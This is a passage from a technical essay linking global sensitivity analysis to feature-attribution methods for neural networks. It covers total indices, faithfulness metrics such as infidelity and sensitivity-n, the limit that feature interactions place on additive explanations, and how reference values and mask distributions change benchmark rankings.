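and D is the output's total variance. The proof is short. Let u be the sum of all the components that contain input i. The variance of u is the numerator of the total index, and u has the same derivative with respect to xᵢ as f, since the remaining components don't depend on xᵢ. With the other inputs fixed, u averages to zero over xᵢ. A classical inequality states that a function on the interval from 0 to 1 with a mean of zero has a mean square of at most 1/π² times the mean square of its derivative. In other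 words, a function can't stray far from its mean without having a slope somewhere. Averaging over the other inputs gives the bound.

If νᵢ is close to zero relative to D, the total index must also be close to zero, and the analyst can fix the input. In a neural network, a single backward pass gives the derivatives for all the inputs, so the number of passes doesn't grow with d as N(d + 2) does.

A large νᵢ is much less informative. Sobol' and Kucherenko constructed a function of four inputs in which inputs 1 and 2 each have a total index of 0.289, and inputs 3 and 4 each have 0.237. The derivative-based bounds on these indices are 0.354, 0.938, 0.288 and 0.288, in order, which make input 2 look more important than the other three combined. Its bound is so high because the function includes a term in the fifth power of input 2. This term is steep near the ends of the range and almost flat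 elsewhere, so it adds a lot to the average squared slope but little to the variance.

A zero gradient at one point doesn't rule an input out. The function sin π(x − ½) rises from −1 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. Its only input has a total index of 1, but the slope at x = 1 is zero. Similarly, when a classifier is almost certain of its answer, small changes to any pixel can have almost no effect, even though replacing some of the pixels would change the answer.

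The theorem requires squared derivatives averaged over the whole input distribution, so averaging gradients doesn't necessarily solve the problem. SmoothGrad averages signed gradients over noisy copies of one image, so positive and negative slopes can cancel, and the copies all lie close to the original. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a single line. The theorem also doesn't cover functions with jumps, such as a decision tree, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, even with respect to the inputs it uses.

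The constant in the bound depends on the input distribution. For a normally distributed input with variance σᵢ², Sobol' and Kucherenko replace 1/π² with σᵢ². *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures* (Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues, 2012) extended the result to a much wider class of distributions. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) stresses that the value of this screening, which takes little computation, depends on how accurate the constant is. According to *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024), some heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are relatively common, don't satisfy the usual inequality, but weighting the derivatives can provide a replacement.

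### Total indices on image masks

*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) turns the total index into an attribution method for images. The method divides the image into an 11 × 11 grid of 121 regions. Each region has a mask value between 0 and 1 that fades its pixels towards a reference value, so a region can be partly present. The method draws the mask values for A and B from a Sobol' sequence, a list of points that covers the space more evenly than random numbers do, and runs the classifier on the masked images. It then computes each region's total index with Jansen's estimator and enlarges the grid of indices into a heatmap. With N = 32, this takes 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 runs of the classifier, compared with the 8,000 recommended for RISE.

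One of Fel and colleagues' tests, the Pointing Game, counts how often the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box that people have drawn around the object. On the VOC07 photographs with the classifier ResNet50, the total index scored 89.6 percent and RISE scored 86.4 percent. The total index took about 6 seconds per explanation on that classifier, compared with 13 for RISE. But the Pointing Game measures agreement with people, and a classifier may rely on the background, so they also ran the deletion test on 2,000 images. They reported insertion scores in a supplement. The last column of the table shows the difference between the insertion and deletion scores for ResNet50V2, which is reasonable to calculate here because both tests used grey as the reference value.

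| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total index | 0.121 | 0.370 | 0.249 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.123 | 0.264 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.127 | 0.546 | 0.419 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.141 | 0.524 | 0.383 |
| Random order | 0.235 | 0.233 | −0.002 |
| Occlusion | 0.350 | 0.154 | −0.196 |

The total index has the best deletion score, but RISE and Grad-CAM score much better on insertion and on the difference between the two. Fel and colleagues prefer deletion because insertion depends heavily on the first few pixels restored to a blank image, when the input is still far from the image being explained. This is a fair reason if the question concerns small departures from the original, but it is less convincing for this method, whose masks fade the average region halfway to grey.

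They also cite the deletion scores as evidence that interactions matter, because ranking regions by first-order index scored 0.170 instead of 0.121. I'd expect a difference even without interactions.

With 121 regions, the first-order indices average at most 1/121, or about 0.008. The estimator computes each one by subtracting one much larger estimate from another, so with only 32 rows, the sampling error can easily exceed the index. The total-index estimator averages squares of small differences and has much less noise, so it could produce a better ranking for that reason alone.

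A total index has no sign, so a region that lowers the class probability can score as high as one that raises it. Fel and colleagues tried to restore the sign by covering each region alone and recording whether the output rose or fell. On ResNet50V2 this worsened both scores, to 0.145 on deletion and 0.258 on insertion. The sign comes from a single change to the full image, so it has the weakness of leave-one-out. Occlusion, which uses the size of that change as its score, did worse than a random order on both tests. Even meaningless scores should do about as well as random ones, so this result is a reason to treat the occlusion figures with caution.

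Fel and colleagues used global sensitivity analysis to produce the explanation but did not change the test, so the scores depend only on how the total indices order the regions, not on whether the indices are accurate. To check convergence, they compared rankings from smaller samples with the method's own ranking after 10,000 runs, which measures stability. A good score also does not mean that the heatmap will help anyone. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a thesis, reports that attribution methods were of little use to real users trying to understand models in complex cases, although they were sufficient for finding biases in simpler ones.

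The method's results on text depended on how many words the masks removed. Fel and colleagues explained a film-review classifier built on the language model BERT, then deleted up to 20 words per review in the order given by the signed total indices. When the masks kept half of the words on average, the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.598, clearly worse than the 0.531 for removing one word at a time. The score improved to 0.553 when the masks kept 90 percent of the words, and to 0.527 at 95 percent, slightly better than single removals.

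## How much of a model's behaviour one number per feature can explain

Ten attribution scores imply a prediction for each of the 1,024 masks, because replacing any group of features should lower the output by the sum of the group's scores. Three widely used faithfulness metrics check such sums on random changes to the input. The best result an attribution can get on these metrics depends on the model, because sums of scores can't reproduce interactions between features.

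### Three tests of summed scores

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, started from two attributions of the same handwritten zero. When they deleted pixels in the order given by leave-one-out, the output changed faster at first. After about 20 pixels, the order given by integrated gradients had the larger effect. They suspected that leave-one-out was better at describing pixels in isolation and integrated gradients at describing many pixels together, so they wanted a test that covers every group size. An attribution satisfies their property, sensitivity-n, if every group S of n features obeys

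Σ φᵢ (over the features in S) = f(x) − f(x with the features in S set to zero)

There are far too many groups of features to check them all, so Ancona and colleagues drew 100 random groups of each size n, from one feature to about 80 percent of the features. For each size, they computed the Pearson correlation between the sum of a group's attributions and the change in the model's output when that group is removed, and averaged it over a thousand inputs. The correlation is 1 when the plotted pairs lie exactly on a rising straight line.

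Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, used nearly the same calculation for faithfulness correlation:

corr( Σ φᵢ over S, f(x) − f(x with S at its reference values) ), over random groups S of one fixed size

The tester picks a single group size and a reference value, which was either zero or the average of the data in their experiments.

Infidelity measures squared error instead of correlation. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined it as

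INFD = E[ ( IᵀΦ − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )² ]

where I is a random change subtracted from the input, Φ lists a score per unit of change for each feature, and IᵀΦ is the drop that those scores predict. If I replaces a group of features with reference values, IᵀΦ is the sum of the group's scores φᵢ. The tester chooses the distribution of I. Yeh and colleagues suggest noisy reference values or, for images, removing random squares, since deleting scattered pixels loses little information when their neighbours remain. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) first multiplies the scores by whatever constant fits best, so that an attribution doesn't lose merely for being on the wrong scale.

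The German research centre DFKI lists these tests among the most influential in its catalogue of metrics for explanations. By the standards of sensitivity analysis, they improve on leave-one-out because they can change many features at once, and on deletion curves because they test every attribution on the same changes.

### The additive share

Suppose the tester decides whether to keep each feature by an independent coin toss, which need not be fair. The variance decomposition then gives an exact limit on how well any attribution can do.

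1. A switch has only two values, and a straight line fits any two points. The main effect of feature i is therefore bᵢ(zᵢ − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of keeping the feature and bᵢ is its mean elementary effect.
2. The masked model is its mean, plus these straight-line terms, plus interactions.
3. An attribution predicts a constant plus Σ φᵢzᵢ, which contains no interactions.
4. The interaction components are uncorrelated with every main effect. With the best constant, the mean squared error of the prediction is therefore

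Σ (bᵢ − φᵢ)² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the interactions

The attribution affects only the first term, which is zero when φᵢ = bᵢ for every feature. Even then, the prediction explains only the variance due to main effects. The share of total variance due to main effects is the additive share, A, which equals the sum of the first-order indices and is the most that one number per feature can explain.

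For the correlation, let r be the correlation between the attribution's prediction and the additive part of the model. The interactions contribute nothing to the covariance, so

correlation with the output = r × √A

Since r is at most 1, no attribution can score above √A. The tests compare drops from the full input's output rather than the outputs themselves, but the correlation is the same because this only reverses the sign of both quantities and adds constants.

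The limit follows almost directly from the variance decomposition, and it has been published in other terms. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) show that when all masks are equally likely, the best approximation using only small sets of features keeps the model's own coefficients for those sets, and its error is the sum of the squares of the remaining coefficients. For sets of one feature, this approximation gives the Banzhaf value, a measure from the study of voting power, which is the bᵢ above when each feature has even odds of being masked. Ancona and colleagues had already proved that the methods they compared satisfy sensitivity-n at every n only if the model behaves linearly. They explained that one number per feature leaves too few degrees of freedom for interactions. The additive share replaces that yes-or-no result with a percentage.

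In the three-feature model with even odds, the additive share is 0.931, so no attribution's correlation with the output can exceed 0.965. The Shapley values reach this maximum because they equal the mean elementary effects in this model, even though a different feature order scores better on the insertion test. The earlier exclusive-or model, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is present, has no main effects. Its additive share is therefore zero, and every attribution has zero correlation with the output.

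The additive share also depends on how often the masks keep each feature. If the tester keeps each feature of the exclusive-or model with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, the share rises from 0 to 0.78. Most masks then keep both features or drop only one, and dropping one raises the output from 0 to 1. A score of −0.8 for each feature predicts this well. Anyone who reports an additive share therefore needs to report the probability of keeping each feature too.

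### Groups of a fixed size

Sensitivity-n and faithfulness correlation don't mask features independently, because every group in a calculation has the same size. If one feature is in the group, the others are slightly less likely to be. With d features, the mask entries for any two have a correlation of −1/(d − 1). The first-order indices then no longer add up to the largest share of the output's variance that one number per feature can explain. That limit is instead the R² (share of variance explained) of a linear regression of the output on masks of that size.

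The table shows how four attributions of the three-feature model score under each scheme. The first column of results weights all eight masks equally.

| Attribution | All masks | One feature removed | Two features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values (2.25, 1.25, 1) | 0.965 | 0.756 | 0.945 |
| Leave-one-out (1.5, 0.5, 1) | 0.934 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each feature added alone (3, 2, 1) | 0.957 | 0.5 | 1 |
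| Equal scores (1, 1, 1) | 0.908 | undefined | undefined |

With only three groups of each size and three scores to adjust, some attribution always fits perfectly, but a different one fits at each size. With ten features there are 252 groups of five, so a perfect fit is no longer guaranteed. Ancona and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. In all their experiments, the correlation for leave-one-out was perfect at n = 1, by construction, and fell steadily as n grew. On one shallow network that classified film reviews, every method scored close to 1 at almost every size, which suggests that the network was nearly additive.

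The last row of the table shows that uninformative scores can do well under independent masks. Equal scores contain no information about which feature matters, yet their sums correlate at 0.908 with the output, because keeping more features generally raises it. Fixing the group size removes this effect, but then adding 100 to every score doesn't change the correlation, since every sum rises by the same amount. Testing whether the scores have the right sizes, and not just the right differences, therefore requires groups of several sizes.

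### The attribution with the least infidelity

Infidelity requires the predicted drop to be zero when nothing changes, so the fit has no free constant. In the three-feature model with even odds, the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.281. The scores 2.0625, 1.0625 and 0.8125 give the lowest possible infidelity, 0.176. Both infidelities are above the interaction variance of 0.141, which is the lowest error possible with a free constant. Restoring feature 3 always raises the output by 1, but the attribution with the lowest infidelity gives it 0.8125, because its score also has to fit part of an interaction between the other two features.

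Yeh and colleagues worked out the best attribution for any distribution of changes. Sarpong and Commey identify it as a generalised least-squares solution, meaning that it comes from a form of regression. Several familiar methods turn out to be the best answer to one version of the test:

- tiny changes to single features give the gradient
- removing single features gives leave-one-out
- replacing everything at once is satisfied by any scores that add up to the whole gap
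- random masks that favour nearly full and nearly empty inputs, with suitable weights, give the Shapley values

A method can therefore get the best infidelity score because the tester chose the changes the method is built for. Yeh and colleagues confirmed that SHAP had the lowest infidelity when they used the Shapley weights.

A study with sixteen participants also checked infidelity against people's judgement. The participants saw explanations of two classifiers of birds and frogs, one of which relied on the picture and the other on a caption beside it, and had to say which mattered. They were right 88 percent of the time with the explanation that minimised infidelity, which had an infidelity of 0.00, and 47 to 53 percent of the time with three gradient-based ones. But the test replaced either the picture or the caption, never both, so an interaction between them couldn't have raised the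 infidelity.

### Lower bounds on the error

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) studies how large the errors of additive scores must be in the worst cases. For a given model, it adds up the absolute error over all 2^d groups of features and uses linear programming to bound the smallest total that any scores can achieve. The paper attributes these errors to correlated features, but the models in its proofs have interactions, which can exist without any correlation in the data.

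Their first model multiplies d switches together, so it outputs 1 only if every feature is present. For deletion, they solved the problem for 2 to 20 features and fitted a curve to the results. The curve gives a smallest total error of about 185,000 for 20 features. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the error keeps growing exponentially as features are added. For insertion on the same model, the smallest total error is at most 1, because giving every feature a score of zero is wrong only for the group that contains all the features.

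The gap between 185,000 and 1 again comes from the missing constant. An insertion prediction starts from the empty input's output, 0, which is also the output for nearly every other mask. A deletion prediction starts from the full input's output, 1, and the scores then have to match an output that falls as much when one feature is removed as when all 20 are.

You and colleagues used the sum of two overlapping products to make insertion hard as well. The smallest total error again appeared to grow exponentially. But the number of groups doubles with each added feature, so the total can grow while the average error shrinks. In the deletion case, 185,000 spread over 1,048,576 groups is only 0.18 per group. For the two overlapping products with 18 features, an attribution of all zeros explains nothing, yet its total insertion error is 128 over 262,144 groups, or about 0.0005 per group.

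The additive share describes the failure better. For a single product of d features with even odds, the share is d/(2^d − 1). That is 67 percent for two features, 43 percent for three and 1 percent for ten. With ten features, almost all the variation comes from the interaction, however small that variation is.

You et al. also prove that scoring groups of features can eliminate the error. If the model is a sum of m terms, each involving its own set of features, m group scores are enough, because each interaction gets its own score. An insertion test counts a group's score only when all its members are present, and a deletion test counts it as lost as soon as one member is missing.

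### Two reasons for a low score

Sensitivity analysts have long faced a similar limit. A simple way to rank inputs is to run the model at random settings and fit a linear regression, as in the flood example. Multiplying each coefficient by its input's standard deviation and dividing by the output's makes the coefficients comparable. If the inputs are independent, the squares of these standardised coefficients add up to the regression's R². Analysts trust the ranking only if R² is high. If it is low, the coefficients describe only a small part of the model's behaviour, so the analyst needs another method, such as the variance-based indices.

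A linear fit to a river model can have a low R² because of curved effects or interactions. When the inputs are independent on/off masks, only interactions can lower R², and each squared standardized coefficient exactly equals that feature's first-order index.

Faithfulness tests usually report the equivalent of the fit without the limit. This is a problem because the reported correlation equals r × √A, so a value of 0.6 could come from a mediocre attribution of an additive model (r = 0.6, A = 1) or a perfect attribution of a model dominated by interactions (r = 1, A = 0.36).

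In Bhatt and colleagues' tests, SHAP scored 0.62 on a network trained on the Adult dataset, with zero as the reference value and two features replaced at a time. No other method scored higher. The highest score possible with one number per feature could be anywhere from 0.62 to 1, so the table doesn't show whether SHAP did well. On a network that predicted sepsis from hospital records, with ten features replaced at a time, SHAP scored 0.31, while DeepLIFT, which passes scores backwards through the network, scored 0.84. The limit for that network must be at least 0.84, so interactions between features can't explain why SHAP scored so low.

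Yeh and colleagues reported the infidelity of the best possible attribution alongside that of the others. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, SHAP's infidelity was 5.78 and the minimum, estimated by sampling, was 2.27. About two fifths of SHAP's error would therefore have remained even with the best scores. Yeh and colleagues didn't report how much the model's output varied, so it isn't clear whether 2.27 is a large or small part of its behaviour.

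A tester can often estimate the limit without running the model again by regressing the recorded outputs on the masks. This requires many more masks than features. Ancona and colleagues' 100 groups would not be enough for a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, because a regression with 784 coefficients can fit 100 outputs perfectly whatever the model does.

### Measurements on language models

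Kang and colleagues measured R² directly. For each text, they drew 10,000 random masks that they hadn't used for fitting and checked how well each explanation predicted the model's output. In one task, DistilBERT, a small language model, classified film reviews, and the features were words. Another task used HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The features were sentences, the model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the output measured how likely the model was to produce its original answer.

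On the shortest inputs, they could also fit every interaction up to a chosen size. The table gives the average R² for inputs with 8 to 15 features.

| Largest interaction in the fit | Film reviews | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (Banzhaf values) | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Pairs | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Triples | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Sets of four | 1.00 | 0.84 |

Because the masks were equally likely, the first row estimates the additive share, and each later row adds the variance due to interactions of the next size. Single words account for 84 percent of the variance in the reviews, and pairs for most of the rest. In HotpotQA, single sentences account for only 38 percent and sets of three or more for 37 percent, which makes sense for questions that require several facts at once. The highest correlation that one number per feature can reach is about 0.92 for the reviews and 0.62 for HotpotQA, so a score of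 0.6 would be close to the maximum for HotpotQA but poor for the reviews.

SHAP's R² was 0.62 on the short reviews and −1.09 on HotpotQA. A negative value means the explanation predicted worse than giving the average output every time. Kang and colleagues point out that Shapley values have to add up to the full output and aren't designed to fit random masks. This requirement lowers R² even in the three-feature model, where the Shapley values have an R² of 0.863 if the prediction must match the model's output on the empty and full inputs, and 0.931 if it doesn't have to. A correlation would hide this error because it ignores constant offsets and scaling.

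Longer inputs have too many possible interactions to list. Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, relies on most of them being negligible. It chooses masks using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals, so that each large interaction leaves a recognisable pattern in the outputs. SPEX identifies an interaction from its pattern, subtracts its effect and repeats the process. On reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, SPEX achieved an R² of 0.71 with an average of 82 terms, compared with 0.59 for Banzhaf values. On HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 127 sentences, the figures were 0.63 and 0.53. The Banzhaf figures probably understate the additive share for long inputs, since errors in estimating more than a thousand scores also lower R².

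SPEX needed between 16,000 and 43,000 model runs per input in these experiments. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this about tenfold by using another regularity. When several features interact strongly, smaller sets of the same features usually do too. On two tasks, on average, more than 80 percent of the sets formed by removing one feature from an important set were also important. ProxySPEX fits boosted decision trees, which pick up such nested interactions easily, to the model's outputs for randomly masked inputs, then extracts the interactions from the trees.

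Across four datasets, ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25 percent more faithful on average than an additive fit. The additive fit's faithfulness levelled off as the number of runs grew, while ProxySPEX kept improving. This is expected from the limit, because more runs reduce the error in estimating the scores but can't remove the variance due to interactions. These results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the additive share could be quite different for the largest models in use in 2026.

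One number per feature can fit a model's behaviour well across all masks without showing what a particular feature does. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, labelled features by how their effect changes when others are present. Some act the same way regardless, while others are redundant or work only in combination. On eight real datasets, 45 to 57 percent of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values received different labels. The exact percentage depends on the threshold Oh set for a relevant effect. In a model of medical insurance costs, smoking had a large effect by itself, but its interaction with the other features changed sign at a body-mass index of 30.

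## How the reference value and input distribution decide the result

A variance index describes a model together with a distribution for its inputs, so one model can have many sets of indices. Take the formula

Y = 2X₁ + X₂

with independent inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1. A uniform input whose range has width w has a variance of w²/12. The two terms therefore contribute 4/12 and 1/12 to the output variance, and the indices are 0.8 and 0.2. If X₂ ranges from 0 to 4 instead, its term contributes 16/12 and the indices become 0.2 and 0.8. The formula is the same, but the ranking has reversed.

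### Searching for the distribution that changes the answer

The distribution is often a guess. An analyst who has only a best estimate for an input may give it a uniform range of, say, 30 percent either side. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, worked out how to measure the effect of such a guess without running the model again. They treat an index as a function of the input distribution and look for the nearby distribution that changes it most:

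1. Estimate the indices from a sample of model runs, as usual.
2. Divide the input space into cells. For each cell, use the existing runs to estimate whether the index would rise or fall if the cell became slightly more probable.
3. Raise the probability density in the cells that push the index one way, lower it in the others, and rescale so that the total probability is still 1.
4. Recompute all the indices by reweighting the runs. If the new distribution makes a region twice as likely, each run from that region counts double.
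5. Try shifts of different sizes, and discard any that increase the sampling error too much. Hart and Gremaud allow it to grow by half.

A second paper, *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018), changes each input's own distribution while keeping the inputs independent. Its main example is a model of a contaminant spreading through a flowing fluid. The model has nine inputs, including the strength and position of the source and the speed of the flow, and each can vary by up to 30 percent either side of its nominal value. With 10,000 samples and uniform distributions, the strength of the source had the highest total index. It dropped to fifth under one of the shifted distributions, and under another its index was far higher than any other input's. Three other inputs had almost no influence under any of the distributions. An analyst could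 therefore hold those three constant with some confidence, but couldn't say which input matters most without first justifying the choice of distribution.

Reweighting can only change how much each existing run counts. If both inputs of 2X₁ + X₂ had ranged from 0 to 1, no set of weights could show what happens when X₂ reaches 4. Hart and Gremaud recommend starting with a wide range for each input, with more probability near the nominal value. The search can also miss a problem. In their tests on the Lorenz system, a simplified model of atmospheric convection, the indices looked robust in one case only because the automatic division into cells never split the range of one input. That input had very little probability at one end of its range, which kept every shift small.

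### How often to keep each feature

People who test faithfulness choose two distributions, often without calling them that. One determines how often each mask occurs, and the other determines which values replace the missing features.

Someone who has run the model on all 1,024 masks of a ten-feature input can reweight the results to calculate every main effect and index for any probability of keeping a feature, without running the model again. In the three-feature model, restoring feature 2 raises the output by 2 without feature 1 and by 0.5 with it. If p is the probability of keeping each feature, the mean effect of feature 2 is 2 − 1.5p, while the effect of feature 3 is always 1. Feature 2 therefore has the larger first-order index when p is below 2/3, and feature 3 has the larger one when p is above 2/3. The order of the total indices switches at p = 0.8 because they also count feature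 2's interaction with feature 1. A tester who keeps each feature with probability 0.7 would therefore rank feature 3 above feature 2 by first-order index, but below it by total index.

Testers who fade features in gradually must also choose a path from the reference to the full input. *DECAF* (You, 2026) compared photographs with copies that had the same object but a different background, and measured how differently a classifier scored the two as both emerged from the same blurred image. Revealing the images patch by patch instead of all at once raised the average difference by a factor of about 1.8, although the blurred starting point and the finished images were the same. The path also changed how the 72 classifiers ranked by the size of this difference. The rankings from the two paths had a correlation of only 0.17 or 0.26, depending on how the new backgrounds were chosen.

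### A reference value is also a distribution

A fixed reference value is a distribution with all its probability on one point. Changing the reference value creates new inputs, so the tester needs to run the model on them.

For the formula 2x₁ + x₂, the effect of restoring a feature depends on its reference value. Suppose the input to be explained is (1, 4) and the reference values are r₁ and r₂. Restoring feature 1 changes the output by 2(1 − r₁), and restoring feature 2 changes it by 4 − r₂. The indices in the table assume that the tester keeps each feature half the time.

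| Reference values | Effect of feature 1 | Effect of feature 2 | Index of feature 1 | Index of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| (0, 3) | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

These are the same two pairs of indices as before, because the distance from the reference value now takes the place of the input's range. When the distance is zero, as it was for overdue debt in the credit example, the feature can't have any effect. For the same reason, replacing pixels with black is a poor test on images with a black background.

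Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three kinds of replacement. Let S be the set of kept features, x their actual values, and F the original model.

- Baseline replacement sets every other feature to a fixed reference value b and uses F(x_S, b).
- Marginal replacement draws the other features from the data without regard to the kept ones and averages the output: E[F(x_S, X₋S)].
- Conditional replacement draws them only from values compatible with the kept ones: E[F(X) | X_S = x_S].

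If the model is linear, marginal replacement gives the same result as baseline replacement that uses each feature's mean as its reference value. If the features are independent, conditional replacement gives the same result as marginal replacement, because the values of the kept features don't change the distribution of the others. All three agree when the features are independent, the reference values are the means, and the model is multilinear, meaning that its output changes linearly with each feature when the others stay fixed.

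Replacing features with their means can give a different result from averaging the model's output over the data. For F = x², where x has mean 0 and variance 1, replacing x with its mean gives 0, while averaging over the data gives 1. Correlation can cause a difference even when the function is multilinear. For x₁x₂, where both features have mean 0 and are correlated, replacing both with their means gives 0, while averaging over the data gives their covariance. Conditional replacement can credit a feature for the effect of another feature correlated with it, even in a linear model.

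Marginal replacement averages over many reference points, so the tester still has to choose the dataset they come from, and the result depends on that choice. Marginal replacement also combines kept and replaced values that may never occur together. Conditional replacement avoids such combinations, but the tester has to estimate the conditional distribution, which is difficult for images and text.

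### Eleven ways to blank out part of an image

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues measured how much this choice affects published metrics. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using the classifier ResNet50, and repeated the test with different reference types. There were 11 types in all:

- random noise, either uniform or normally distributed
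- a single colour, which could be black, a random colour, or the mean or median colour of the dataset
- material from the image itself, such as its average colour or its own pixels shuffled locally or across the whole image
- scrambled frequencies, which keep either the strengths or the positions of the image's wave patterns

The ranking of attribution methods by deletion score changed greatly with the reference value, while the ranking by insertion score was much more stable. On a vision transformer, deletion rankings were just as unreliable as on ResNet50, and insertion rankings were somewhat less stable.

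Changing how pixels are replaced can easily reverse a method's rank. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, compared three attribution methods on handwritten digits. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes scores backwards through the network, came last when they replaced pixels with uniform noise and first when they blurred them.

| Method | Uniform noise | Blur |
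|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency (the plain gradient) | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Both replacements are common in the literature, so a researcher could pick the one that favours a new method without the choice looking unusual. Wickstrøm and colleagues treat this as an attack on the metric and search the accepted settings for the one that most improves a chosen method's score relative to the other methods. This resembles Hart and Gremaud's search for the least favourable distribution, except that each new setting needs new model runs. As a defence, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods across many settings instead of one.

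### Linear models have the same problem

Picard and colleagues found the same dependence in a linear model with weights wᵢ, so these reversals may not be due to the complexity of neural networks. With zero as the reference value, deleting feature i lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ. The model is additive, so the best deletion order starts with the features that have the largest wᵢxᵢ.

Several attribution methods produce exactly that order in a linear model. Gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and occlusion rank features by wᵢxᵢ when they use zero as the reference. RISE does too, because its scores are wᵢxᵢ/2 plus a constant shared by all features.

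The second result concerns a perturbation that adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to each selected feature. On average, this changes the output by wᵢ/2, whatever the feature's value. The paper concludes that the best deletion order follows the weights alone, which is the order given by saliency and SmoothGrad. But the proof has a sign error. Adding positive noise to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so perturbing the largest weights first gives the worst deletion score. The conclusion holds if the tester subtracts the noise instead. In both versions, the feature values xᵢ don't affect the order, so the result still differs from the one for the zero reference.

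The experiments replaced the pixel with uniform noise instead of adding noise to it. In a linear model, replacing a feature with noise that averages ½ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − ½) on average, the same amount as replacing it with a constant reference of ½, which is mid-grey.

Each of these orders is correct for a different comparison. The weights describe how the output responds to equal changes in every feature, and wᵢxᵢ describes what happens when each feature is set to zero. A test that uses one reference value can mark down an attribution that is correct for another. For example, the declined applicant's attribution explains the gap from an applicant at the 75th percentile, so a test that replaces facts with zeros would check a different comparison.

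### Removing information without producing strange images

Picard and colleagues also asked why insertion rankings were more stable. They measured how far each altered image was from the training distribution by taking the distance between its activations inside the network and those of the closest training image. An average of 80 percent of the insertion score came from images well outside the training distribution, while most of the deletion score came from images much closer to it.

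Insertion starts with an image made entirely of reference values, which is about as unfamiliar to the classifier as any image in the test. Picard and colleagues argue that the test favours attribution methods that quickly restore something the classifier recognises. The same methods can do this well with many different references, so their ranking stays stable. If that explanation is right, agreement between insertion rankings from different references is weak evidence that the rankings are correct, because all of them could reflect how the classifier handles unfamiliar images.

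Picard and colleagues wanted a reference that removes the information in the replaced pixels while keeping the image familiar. They measured how much information was removed by how far the classifier's raw class scores shrank. Among the existing references, those that removed more information also made the images less familiar. With many of the existing references, the classifier often still predicted a class with high confidence when the whole image consisted of reference values.

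Filling deleted regions with plausible content from a generative model can restore the evidence that the test was meant to remove. Suppose a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it. When the tester deletes the snow, the generative model uses the rest of the snowy scene to fill the gap with more snow. The classifier's output barely changes, so an attribution that correctly highlighted the snow gets a poor deletion score. In another example, one explanation selected random pixels and another selected coherent regions, but the filled-in images had the same content and so the same deletion scores.

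They therefore designed a reference that depends on the classifier but not on the image. They start from the dataset's average frequency strengths and adjust the positions of the wave patterns until the activations in the network's second-to-last layer are as close to zero as possible. The last layer then receives almost no information, and its output comes almost entirely from its built-in constants. This reference removed information more efficiently than existing ones and stayed closer to the training distribution.

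The evidence for the new reference is its performance on those two measures, which doesn't establish that it ranks attribution methods correctly. It also doesn't establish that a patch of the reference carries no information inside a photograph, even if the complete image carries little. The reference images look very different from one network to another, so a tester who compares two classifiers would be changing the reference along with the model. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the program may not find the best solution.

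### Combining insertion and deletion

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) had earlier proposed a simpler solution in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. They compared three attribution methods by removing either the most or the least important patches first. They filled the gaps with parts of random training images or with content from a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

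| Replacement | Removed first | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | Most important | Integrated gradients | LRP | Saliency |
| Training images | Least important | LRP | Saliency | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | Most important | LRP | Saliency | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | Least important | Integrated gradients | LRP | Saliency |

Integrated gradients came first in two of the four tests and last in the other two. Switching only the replacement or only the direction moved it from one end of the ranking to the other, but switching both left the whole ranking unchanged.

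Blücher and colleagues measured how much of the original prediction survives when patches are replaced in random order, using the average area under the random deletion curve. This area varied most with the type of replacement, with an interquartile range of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of patches, 0.055 for the model and 0.037 for the patches' shape. The model still mattered in some cases. Replacing patches with the dataset's mean colour had a large effect on one version of ResNet50 and a small effect on another with the same architecture but different training. The former quickly stopped recognising the object, while the latter had learned to ignore blank patches and still made confident predictions with much of the image gone.

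Tests with similar scores gave similar rankings. The researchers then combined the insertion and deletion tests into one measure, the symmetric relevance gain, which is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. They report that it ranked attribution methods consistently across 40 set-ups.

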